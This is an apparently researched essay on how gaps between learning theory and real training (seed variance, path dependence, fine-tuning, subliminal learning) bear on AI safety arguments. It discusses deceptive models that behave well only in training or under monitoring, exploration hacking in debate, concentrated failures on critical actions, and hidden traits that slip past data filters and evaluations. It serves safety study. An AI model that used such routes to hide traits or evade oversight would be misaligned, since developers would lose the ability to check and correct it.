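A region of weights can have a high posterior probability because its loss is low, or because a large volume of weights has nearly the same loss. Singular learning theory uses a number λ, the *local learning coefficient*, to measure how fast that volume shrinks as the loss is required to be closer to its minimum. Suppose a network has one weight, θ, and its loss is θ². The weights with a loss below ε lie between −√ε and √ε, a width proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is θ⁴, the width is proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. The second solution is flatter and counts as simpler, because the weight needs less precision. With n examples, the weights that keep a substantial probability are mostly those with a loss within about 1/n of the lowest, and their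 volume is proportional to n^(−λ).

Taking logarithms leads to the approximation in Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*. The posterior probability of a region is roughly proportional to e^(−F), where

F = nL + λ log n

and L is the loss at the region's minimum. The region with the lower F wins. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.100 and a complexity λ of 60, and a simpler one has a loss of 0.102 and a complexity of 40.

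| Examples | F of the accurate solution | F of the simple solution | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,553 | 1,388 | Simple |
| 100,000 | 10,691 | 10,661 | Simple |
| 117,000 | 12,400 | 12,401 | About equal |
| 1,000,000 | 100,829 | 102,553 | Accurate |

The two are equal when 0.002n = 20 log n, which happens at about 117,000 examples. With fewer examples, the posterior favours the simpler, less accurate solution. The change is abrupt because F appears in an exponent. At 110,000 examples the odds are about 190,000 to 1 for the simpler solution, and at 125,000 they are about 4 million to 1 against it. The approximation leaves out smaller terms, which could move the crossing point somewhat.

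### Does ordinary training match the posterior?

Most results in singular learning theory concern Bayesian inference, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge, and the weights that SGD finds are not necessarily the most probable ones under the posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives conditions under which the two would agree. The gradient noise would have to be equally strong in every direction and at every point. In the stochastic differential equation for SGD, noise with covariance s²I eventually spreads the weights in proportion to

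exp(−2BL/(ηs²))

where B is the batch size and η the learning rate. Leaving the initial distribution φ aside, this matches the posterior if 2B/(ηs²) equals n.

Real gradient noise varies with direction and position, and a run may end long before the weights could have moved between distant regions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) avoids the second problem by describing SGD only near an optimum, where a constant learning rate keeps the weights moving around it. An engineer can choose the settings so that the distribution of these weights approximates the posterior near that optimum, but the analysis doesn't cover which optimum training reaches.

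Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, 2020) tested the match directly. They trained a network with two hidden layers to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, stopped when it made no errors on 10,000 training images, and recorded how it labelled 100 new images. They did this a million times with different random initial weights. There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images, and a large enough network could produce any of them while fitting the training data perfectly. Mingard and colleagues then drew a million labellings from an approximate posterior.

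The same 913 labellings made up 97.70% of the SGD results and 99.96% of the posterior samples. A few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of each, and their frequencies under the two procedures typically agreed to within a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement, though sometimes looser, when they used Adam and other optimizers, convolutional networks, and a network that classified film reviews. They conclude that networks generalise mainly because random weights are far more likely to produce simple functions than complicated ones, and that SGD adds only second-order effects.

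This is strong evidence for the networks they tested, but those were small, sorted inputs into two classes, and were evaluated on only 50 to 100 test items. The approximate posterior also assumes infinite width, so Aitchison's objection applies, because a Bayesian network of infinite width cannot adapt its features to the data. Mingard and colleagues note that another group found larger differences between SGD and the posterior when it estimated the posterior of finite networks. A factor of ten is a small discrepancy on a scale of 10³⁰, but it would matter to someone estimating the rate of a rare failure. Also, 2.3% of the SGD runs produced labellings that never appeared among the million posterior samples.

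Mingard and colleagues also drew samples from the neural tangent kernel. The samples' average error was 1.69%, close to SGD's 1.88%, but their labellings covered only 65.8% of the SGD results, a difference that comparing average accuracy alone would not have revealed.

In a more recent test, described by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, Liam Carroll and co-workers (2025) trained transformers to infer a linear relationship from examples in the prompt. The transformers first approached a general solution with a lower estimated λ, then converged to one that memorised the training tasks and had a higher estimated λ. The Bayesian posterior would shift between these solutions in the same order as n grew. However, the match is only qualitative and relies on treating more training steps as equivalent to more examples. Deep linear networks show a similar progression from simple to complex solutions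 under plain gradient descent, so the progression is not unique to Bayesian inference.

### When differences between seeds count against the theory

*Path dependence* is the degree to which the final model depends on accidents of its training run. Two runs with different seeds can end differently without contradicting the Bayesian picture, because two samples from a posterior can also differ. The test is whether each outcome's frequency matches its posterior probability, which Mingard and colleagues measured. Even a hundred identical outcomes would not prove the Bayesian picture right, since every run could follow the same route to a solution with low posterior probability.

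By the formula for F, if two solutions fit the training data equally well and their complexities differ by 1, the odds are n to 1 in favour of the simpler one. With 100,000 examples, seeds would split nine to one between the solutions only if the complexities differed by about 0.2, unless the omitted terms compensated. An investigator who keeps finding both solutions with large datasets therefore has some reason to suspect that the path training takes affects which solution it reaches.

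### Same accuracy, different rules

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

On new sentence pairs like those in the training data, the copies' accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. The researchers then tested the copies on a dataset designed to detect reliance on superficial cues. In one group of questions, the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, but a model that only checks for shared words will predict that it does. Accuracy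 on these questions ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

Some of the measured variation between seeds arises only because the test set is small. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. For the smaller model, the error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points across runs. If the error rate were measured on all possible test examples, the estimated standard deviation would be only 0.21, so most of the measured differences came from which examples happened to be in the test set. For the larger model, whose fine-tuning was less stable, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so the differences were mostly real. A range from 0% to 66.2% on a single type of question is far too wide to be explained by the choice of test examples.

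The copies also differed internally. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Jeevesh Juneja and co-workers divided McCoy and colleagues' models into those that used syntax and those that relied on shared words. The two groups lay in separate basins of the loss, separated by a barrier of higher loss. Training that only lowers the loss would therefore leave a model in whichever basin it had entered. This looks like path dependence, but it isn't a direct test of the Bayesian theory without an estimate of each basin's posterior probability.

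### Abilities that only some seeds acquire

McCoy and colleagues varied the seed only in fine-tuning. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated all of pretraining with ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each seed changed the initial weights and the composition of the batches. Average accuracy was consistent across seeds, except in two runs of the largest model where the loss had spiked. Information about grammar and meaning in the models' internal representations also developed similarly across seeds.

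Their individual answers were much less consistent. The researchers measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's κ:

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c)

where p is the share of questions on which two models agree and c is the share expected by chance. On two science tests, κ peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If chance agreement is 25%, a κ of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to 62.5% of questions. These are small models that get many questions wrong, and there is no reason for two models to make the same guess about something neither has learned. Larger models might agree more.

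For some abilities, seeds fall into two distinct groups. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, so "The dog that can swim will bark" becomes "Will the dog that can swim bark?" Moving the first auxiliary instead would produce "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Every question in the training data fitted both rules, but other sentences in the data gave hints about which to learn. In one setting, with six layers and 90% of the hints favouring the correct rule, most of the 80 seeds applied it to every test sentence, while some applied it to none.

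They found a similar split in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights. They replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, then trained 80 copies on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the data, one group of copies scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format, while the rest reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. When the questions made up more than 20%, all the copies learned the format. The split also appeared in the loss on the test questions, so it wasn't an artefact of scoring answers as right or wrong. It did not appear in the training loss.

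This affects forecasts based on one run per model size. Suppose that a successful run scores 90% and a failed run 5%, and that the chance of success rises from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80% over four sizes. The average score rises steadily, from 22% to 39%, 56% and 73%. But the most common score jumps from 5% to 90% between the second size and the third. Someone who saw only one typical run at each size might conclude that the third size was the smallest at which a model could learn the task. In experiments on addition, Zhao and colleagues found that some runs succeeded at sizes well below the one at which most did.

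A model that seems to lack an ability under one seed may also just learn it later in training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined saved checkpoints of the models van der Wal and colleagues had trained. Some of the smallest models never learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, while models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned to do so under all ten seeds. When they learned it varied between seeds, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

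The researchers traced the sudden improvement to attention. They took the last checkpoint before a model could do the task and forced some of its attention heads to use the attention patterns from the next checkpoint. Changing the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the improvement, so the rest of the model was nearly able to do the task, and the main thing missing was a few heads attending to the right tokens. Some differences between seeds therefore look like the "golden path" that Vyas and colleagues described for mini-batch noise, with models moving along the same route at different speeds. Zhao and colleagues' question-forming models are more likely to have taken different routes, because they had learned to apply different rules. An investigator can try to tell the two cases apart by training the failed models for longer and checking whether they catch up.

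### Seeds and safety behaviour

Safety fine-tuning and later changes to a model add further random variation. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measured how harmful models became after fine-tuning with five seeds in each setting. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with 1 billion weights was trained for four passes on Dolly, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers, and its harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. The models generated answers without random sampling, so the difference came from training.

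Fine-tuning raised harmfulness substantially with every seed, so one run would have been enough to discover the problem, but not to estimate its size to within 0.05. A developer who compared two fine-tuning datasets using one run of each could easily choose the worse one.

Seeds can also determine when misbehaviour begins. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a model with 120 billion weights for giving dangerous advice. They tested whether midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the final training, could confine the bad behaviour to conversations that contained a special marker. The midtraining documents described AI systems that misbehave only when the marker is present.

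When nothing was done to confine the misbehaviour, the model gave dangerous advice almost every time by the end of training. But when it started doing so varied so much between seeds that the researchers advise readers to look at the separate runs as well as the averages. Only one set of midtraining documents, which covered several kinds of unsafe behaviour, kept misbehaviour low in ordinary conversations with every seed. The standard alternative, telling the model during training that it is supposed to misbehave, also failed with at least one seed.

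In a second experiment, the researchers also rewarded the model for following precise instructions. That ability improved steadily in every run, so its average across runs described each model reasonably well. A developer who measured only useful abilities could wrongly infer that the seed hardly mattered. Consistent success in a few runs is also limited evidence of safety. Even if five out of five runs succeed, the method's failure rate could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

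These two studies varied the seed after pretraining. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, also varied the pretraining run. They found that the run affects which harmful prompts a model refuses far more than the pretraining data does. The correlation between models was 0.984 when they came from the same run, 0.811 when they came from different runs on the same data, and 0.779 when the data differed too. A developer who retrains a model from scratch should therefore repeat the safety tests, even if the recipe is unchanged.

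### What this means for arguments about deceptive models

Some researchers worry that training could produce a deceptive model, one that behaves well during training because this helps it pursue a different goal later. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger analysed this risk separately for high and low path dependence. If path dependence is low, runs end with the same kind of model whatever happens along the way, and the general biases of training, especially the bias towards simplicity, determine which kind. If it is high, the order of events matters, so a model that acquires the intended goal before it understands its own training may turn out differently from one that understands its training first. Hubinger found reasons to expect deception in both cases.

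The philosopher Joe Carlsmith weighed both kinds of consideration in a 2023 report. A deceptive model might be simpler, because many simple goals would give it a reason to behave well in training, but it has to do extra reasoning to work out how to behave. The path training takes also matters, because training has to reach such a goal in small steps.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use singular learning theory to argue that the posterior can favour a simple, misaligned solution even when the training data specify the intended behaviour perfectly. In the worked example, if the accurate solution is the intended one, the posterior favours the misaligned one until n reaches 117,000. This shows that the outcome is possible in principle. To show that it is likely, they would need values of λ for intended and misaligned solutions to the same realistic task, and they give none.

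The formula also implies that deception would be harder to correct than an ordinary shortcut. A shortcut makes some errors on the training data, so with enough data its higher loss outweighs any advantage from a lower λ. A deceptive model that behaves perfectly in training has the same loss as an honest one. The two then differ only in the term λ log n, so more data of the same kind increases the advantage of whichever solution, deceptive or honest, has the lower λ.

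Counting the possible solutions is not enough to predict which kind training will find, because some may be much more probable than others. In Mingard and colleagues' experiments, most of the 10³⁰ possible labellings are wrong on about half the images, yet almost all the networks found labellings with very few errors. So even if many more goals would lead to deception than to honesty, we can't conclude that deception is likely without knowing how probable each goal is.

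Repeated runs can test some of the premises in these arguments but not others.

| Premise | What experiments with many seeds can show |
|---|---|
| Runs on the same data produce the same kind of model | They can test this directly for any behaviour that researchers can measure, preferably on unfamiliar inputs |
| The order in which a model learns things affects how it ends up | They can show whether early differences predict the final model, and researchers can then change the order deliberately to check the cause |
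| Training favours simpler solutions | They can test this if researchers estimate the complexity of each solution independently of how often it appears |
| A deceptive solution is simpler than an honest one | They can't show this without confirmed examples of both, whose complexity researchers could compare |
| A model that behaves well in every test is honest | They can't show this, because a deceptive model could pass the same tests with every seed |

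The evidence on the first premise is mixed. Models trained with different seeds reach very similar average accuracy, but small models can learn opposite grammatical rules, and models trained on the same data refuse different prompts. Path dependence therefore seems to vary with the behaviour. An argument about deception depends on how path-dependent a model's goals are, which none of these experiments measured. Inferring low path dependence from Mingard and colleagues' results, or high path dependence from McCoy and colleagues', would mean extrapolating a long way from classifiers.

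Repeating the question-formation experiment with a safety behaviour would give evidence more relevant to safety. Researchers could train models from many seeds on prompts that all mention monitoring, so that the examples fit both "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests only when the prompt mentions monitoring". Testing the models on prompts without the mention would show how often each rule appears. Varying the amount of data and estimating λ for each kind of model would then help show whether the frequencies follow the Bayesian formula or depend on what each run learned first. A model that learned the second rule would not necessarily be deceptive, since it could respond to the mention without having a hidden goal.

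## How to judge whether a gap could affect safety-relevant behaviour

There does not seem to be an agreed list of criteria for deciding which gaps matter for safety. A gap can cause trouble by changing what a model does, or by giving people a false belief about what it does. These five questions, which are only a proposal, cover both possibilities:

1. Does the training choice change off-distribution behaviour at matched loss?
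2. Does a safety argument assume the idealisation?
3. Does the effect persist with scale and ordinary tuning?
4. Does it alter rare failures as well as averages?
5. Would it mislead the tools used for checking?

A single answer can show that a gap matters, so the answers do not add up to a score. If a safety argument rests on a false assumption, or a test gives the wrong result, a developer could release an unsafe model even though the training choice itself did no harm. Checking the argument takes the least effort because it needs only careful reading, while the other questions usually need experiments.

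### Safety loss in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on ordinary data can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests, as the experiment with Dolly showed. One fine-tuned model may therefore look safer than another just because it has learned less, so matching the loss is especially important when comparing them.

*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) attributes this to conflicting gradients. Let g_task be the gradient of the task loss and g_safe the gradient of a loss that measures unsafe answers. To first order, one step on the task changes the safety loss by

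−η g_safe · g_task

If the two gradients point in partly opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the safety loss rises. An engineer could try to prevent this by removing the part of g_task that lies along g_safe. Under gradient flow, the safety loss would then stay exactly constant. With finite steps, each update still adds a term proportional to η² times the curvature of the safety loss. Covering the same distance takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, so the total error is roughly proportional to η. Finite step size could therefore determine how much safety the model keeps, even though it may hardly affect the final task loss.

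Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, derive limits on how well a fine-tuned model can do at both safety and capability. The limits depend on how similar the datasets are, how much their contexts overlap, and the shape of the alignment loss. To find out how much of the damage to safety is avoidable in a particular case, an investigator could vary the learning rate, batch size and number of steps, then compare the models at the same task loss. If their rates of harmful answers differ widely, the settings are at least partly responsible. AISI also asks how fast models forget safety constraints over repeated fine-tuning, and whether theory can put an upper bound on that rate. It knows of no earlier work on this.

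### Guarantees that assume training has converged

A post on the research agenda of UK AISI's Alignment Team describes a plan to base safety arguments partly on *asymptotic guarantees*, which are proofs that a training process will produce a system with some property given enough data, time and network capacity. The team's main example is debate, a training game for AI systems in which honest and accurate answers are supposed to be the winning strategy.

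A proof about debate may describe an equilibrium, a state in which no player could do better by changing strategy. As AISI points out, the guarantee then holds only if training converges well enough. Training can fail to converge even in a very simple game, where one player chooses x to minimise xy and the other chooses y to maximise it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. Under gradient flow, the players circle this point at a constant distance. With a finite learning rate η, each update multiplies their distance from it by √(1 + η²), so at η = 0.1 they are 64% further away after 100 steps. Their positive and negative scores mostly cancel, so the average score gives little sign of the problem.

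Getting close to an equilibrium may not be enough either. Suppose training stops when no debater could raise its average score by more than 0.001, and each dishonest answer a debater gives lowers its score by one point. A debater could still be dishonest on one question in 1,000.

UK AISI notes that learning theory can prove convergence to a near-optimum only for convex problems, and training a neural network is not one. It also worries about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying the behaviour that training would reinforce. An argument that training will converge therefore depends on details that a theorist might otherwise ignore. For instance, AISI asks whether there is a critical learning rate for debate fine-tuning that would guarantee convergence to an honest equilibrium.

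### Random and concentrated failures

Even if training converges, the guarantee usually allows a small error rate. Suppose a system takes 10 million actions and fails on 1 in 10,000, or 1,000 in total. Suppose also that 1,000 of its actions are critical, meaning that a single mistake could cause serious harm.

| | Failures fall at random | Failures fall on the critical actions |
|---|---|---|
| Total failures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
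| Expected failures on critical actions | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Chance of at least one critical failure | About 10% | 100% |
| Expected failures in a random test of 10,000 actions | 1 | 1 |

Both columns have the same error rate and the same expected result on the random test. UK AISI observes that standard learning theory treats the failures as random, but that in the worst case a capable model could control where they occur.

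A developer can learn more by testing critical actions separately. If 29 randomly chosen critical actions produced no failures, the developer could rule out with 95% confidence a failure rate above 10% on such actions. This assumes the model behaves the same in tests as in use, which would not be true of a deceptive model.

A training choice could therefore be dangerous even if it leaves the error rate unchanged, because it could change which inputs the model fails on. Chang and colleagues found that identically trained models refuse different prompts, which suggests that such changes can happen quite easily.

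Averages can also hide new failures during fine-tuning. Suppose the safety loss falls by 0.02 on 99 prompts and rises by 1.5 on one. The average loss falls, but the model may now answer a harmful request that it used to refuse. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) recommends limiting the rate of such regressions instead of the average safety loss. This is an improvement, but it doesn't control which prompts the regressions affect.

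### Effects that survive a change of model or settings

An effect that disappears when an engineer retunes the learning rate or uses a larger model is a lower priority than one that persists. *Emergent misalignment* seems to persist. Betley and co-workers reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misaligned in general. Turner and co-workers later found the effect across several model families, sizes and training settings, according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026).

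The assumption that fine-tuning on code affects only how a model writes code could therefore be wrong for many models. However, an effect that appears in every model can still vary greatly in strength, so a developer who needs the rate of misaligned answers has to measure it in their own model. These experiments also depend on unusual training data. They show that narrow training can change behaviour unrelated to the training task, but not which optimizer or batch size makes this more likely.

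### Subliminal learning and the one-step theorem

*Subliminal learning*, which Cloud and co-workers described in 2025, is stranger because the training data appear unrelated to the behaviour. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a teacher model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers, then fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but it sometimes starts naming the cat as its favourite animal.

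Cloud and co-workers also proved a theorem about a single small training step, which Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate in simple terms. Let θ₀ be the weights that teacher and student share at the start, and let θ₀ + Δ be the teacher's weights once it has the trait. Let J be the matrix of slopes that gives the effect of each weight on the outputs the student will imitate. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference then changes the student's weights by

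δ = ηJᵀJΔ

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

Δ · δ = η‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same overlap to show when the student moves closer to the teacher. The squared distance between them changes by ‖δ‖² − 2Δ · δ, which is negative if the overlap is positive and the step is small enough. If the teacher acquired its trait through a small gradient step on some loss, the student's step also lowers that loss, whatever data the student trains on. The exception is a change in the teacher that has no effect on the imitated outputs, so that JΔ = 0.

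An example with two weights shows why the shared start matters. Suppose both weights start at zero, and the second weight is the strength of the trait. The teacher moves to (1, 2). If the numbers it writes depend on the sum of the weights, its output differs from the student's by 3. A step with η = 0.1 then moves the student to (0.3, 0.3), which gives it part of the trait. If the student had a different base model, whose numbers depended on the first weight minus the second, a step to reduce the same difference of 3 would move it to (0.3, −0.3), which weakens the trait.

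The theorem describes only the first step from a shared starting point. Zhang and Chen note that J changes during a long run, so later steps may not stay aligned with the teacher's change. In their experiments with small classifiers, the student's accuracy rose and then fell as the teacher moved further from the starting point. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to many steps in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* and argue that part of the alignment persists. Their student networks learned to classify handwritten digits by imitating a teacher's unrelated outputs on random noise. The researchers call shared initial weights a strict prerequisite in these small networks.

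### Transfer between different base models

Some experiments on language models support this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for three animals transfer between OLMo and Qwen models. After training with an OLMo teacher, the Qwen student named all three animals less often. Cats fell from 2.0% of answers to 1.2%, dogs from 10.1% to 5.2%, and tigers from 8.4% to 2.6%. With the roles reversed, only dogs rose noticeably, from 11.9% to 13.2%, and the paper concludes that transfer did not occur. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a Qwen teacher with 97.6% accuracy at counting letters could improve a Qwen student's letter counting through answers to unrelated questions. A student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

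Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) reached a different conclusion from a larger set of comparisons in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. Using many combinations of settings, they trained students on numbers from teachers with an animal preference, and control students on numbers from a teacher without it. The table shows how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than any control did, and by how many percentage points those students exceeded their own matched controls.

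| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

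Every condition produced far more successful runs than chance would explain. Some published models that were supposed to have different initial weights turned out not to, so the researchers trained replacements for the comparison.

Different controls may explain some of the disagreement. The OLMo and Qwen rates are compared with those of models that had no training on numbers. If training on numbers makes a model less likely to name any animal, that general decline could hide a small transfer. Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by using controls with the same kind of training. The two studies also used different kinds of model. Tang and colleagues worked mostly with small base models that had not been trained as chatbots.

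Another of their experiments suggests how a signal could pass between different models. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, drawing each number as often as it had come first in the teacher's answers. These random numbers still produced 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of the same model in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. So at least some of the signal is a simple statistic, which a different model might also learn from.

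### Applying the five questions

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on text from a teacher with a different base model. The developer removes every mention of unwanted behaviour and argues that no hidden trait can pass to the new model, because transfer requires the two models to share initial weights. An increase of up to one percentage point in the trait would be acceptable.

**Does the safety argument assume the idealisation?** It does, and it also misuses the theorem, which proves that a shared initialisation is enough for some transfer in one small step, not that transfer requires one. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) does claim that transfer requires a shared initialisation, arguing that both models need the same internal structures linking a bias to its effect on the numbers. Tang and colleagues' results contradict that claim.

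**Behaviour probably differs at matched loss.** Long training on numbers made Tang and colleagues' Pythia students worse at modelling ordinary language, but the controls suffered similar damage without acquiring the preference, so general damage can't explain the effect. The researchers did not match the students at exactly the same loss, which would be a useful addition. Sharing initial weights also made a large difference to the strength of transfer, so the developer's precaution does reduce the risk.

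**Does the effect persist with scale and tuning?** The evidence is mixed. Tang and colleagues also tried a method in which the student model generates ordinary text and is trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next token. A preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including from a teacher with 6.9 billion weights. But transfer was weak early in pretraining, and Pythia-160M passed its preference to larger models but picked up little from them. A test on one pair of models, in one direction, would therefore be poor evidence about others.

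The dispute over whether subliminal learning depends on *LoRA* shows how much tuning can matter. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that freezes each weight matrix and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, whose shared dimension is the rank. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank of 8 means training about 66,000 numbers instead of 17 million. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks (8 for the cat trait and 64 for the eagle trait) and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They concluded that it was an artefact of LoRA. In later experiments, with the learning rate retuned at each rank, low ranks transferred the trait too. So did high ranks and full fine-tuning when the student had enough data, up to a million examples. Tang and colleagues also got transfer with full fine-tuning and plain SGD. The original result was therefore partly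 an effect of the settings, much like the optimizer rankings that Choi and colleagues overturned.

**Does the gap change rare failures as well as averages?** When teacher and student shared neither initial weights nor data order, the median increase among the successful runs was 0.8 points, within the developer's margin. But a quarter of those runs, or about 5% of all runs, had increases of at least 2 points. About 1% of all runs had increases of at least 9.4 points, and the largest was 61.1. A developer who looked only at the typical run would approve a method that occasionally transfers the trait strongly. These percentages cover the range of settings the researchers tried, so the risk for one well-chosen recipe could be much lower or higher.

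**Would it mislead the tools used for checking?** The developer's filter finds nothing to remove, because the numbers contain no mention of the trait. Testing the finished model can also miss the trait. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, with Qwen's default instructions at the start of each prompt. At rank 32, the fine-tuned model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same instructions, but in only 12.9% when the instructions were empty. The rate before fine-tuning was 8.9%. An evaluator who left out the default instructions would have missed most of the effect.

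Sampling can also hide a trait, because many evaluations ignore tokens with probabilities below a cutoff. In one full fine-tuning run on numbers, the model almost never named cats for the first thousand steps, although the probability of "cat" was rising steadily. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* adds that nobody can yet reliably predict which traits a training process will pass on, and that an attacker might exploit this through fine-tuning services.

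The gap between the theorem and real training therefore matters for the developer's argument, at least for simple preferences in small models. It may or may not matter for refusals. To find out, an investigator could repeat Tang and colleagues' comparison with a teacher that answers harmful requests, test each student with the instructions that users will have, and report the worst runs as well as the average.

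### Is this research useful for safety?

Some people who work on AI safety think research on why deep learning works is one of the least useful things they could do. Academics and companies already study it, and its main questions have long been open. Explaining why SGD works might also help developers build more capable models. For example, a researcher who discovers that only part of a network matters for performance could remove the rest and use the freed compute to train a larger network. Even one advocate of such research thinks the difference between Adam and SGD is only vaguely connected to alignment.

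Advocates reply that most existing effort goes into improving performance, and that understanding falls further behind as models improve. They also argue that testing a model's answers is not enough if the model might behave well in tests and badly afterwards. A theory that could predict when training produces such a model would provide evidence beyond what tests can offer.

UK AISI has funded research in line with this view. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a project by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli on an optimizer called Energy Conserving Descent. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed it so that its behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make the outcome of training easier to predict. Silverstein and Ganguli will also examine whether it can steer training towards complex, aligned solutions instead of simpler, misaligned ones.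 If it can, the choice of optimizer would be directly relevant to the worry that training favours simple but misaligned solutions. However, they will also test whether a change to attention speeds up training and improves performance, so the objection about capabilities applies to this project too.

The objection that this research could also advance capabilities seems strong against studying every gap for its own sake, but weaker against studying gaps that a safety argument depends on. Finding out which critical actions a model fails on, or whether a safety test misses a hidden trait, does little to help someone build a faster optimizer. Research on convergence is harder to separate from capabilities, because a method that reliably brought debate training to its equilibrium would probably also improve other kinds of training.
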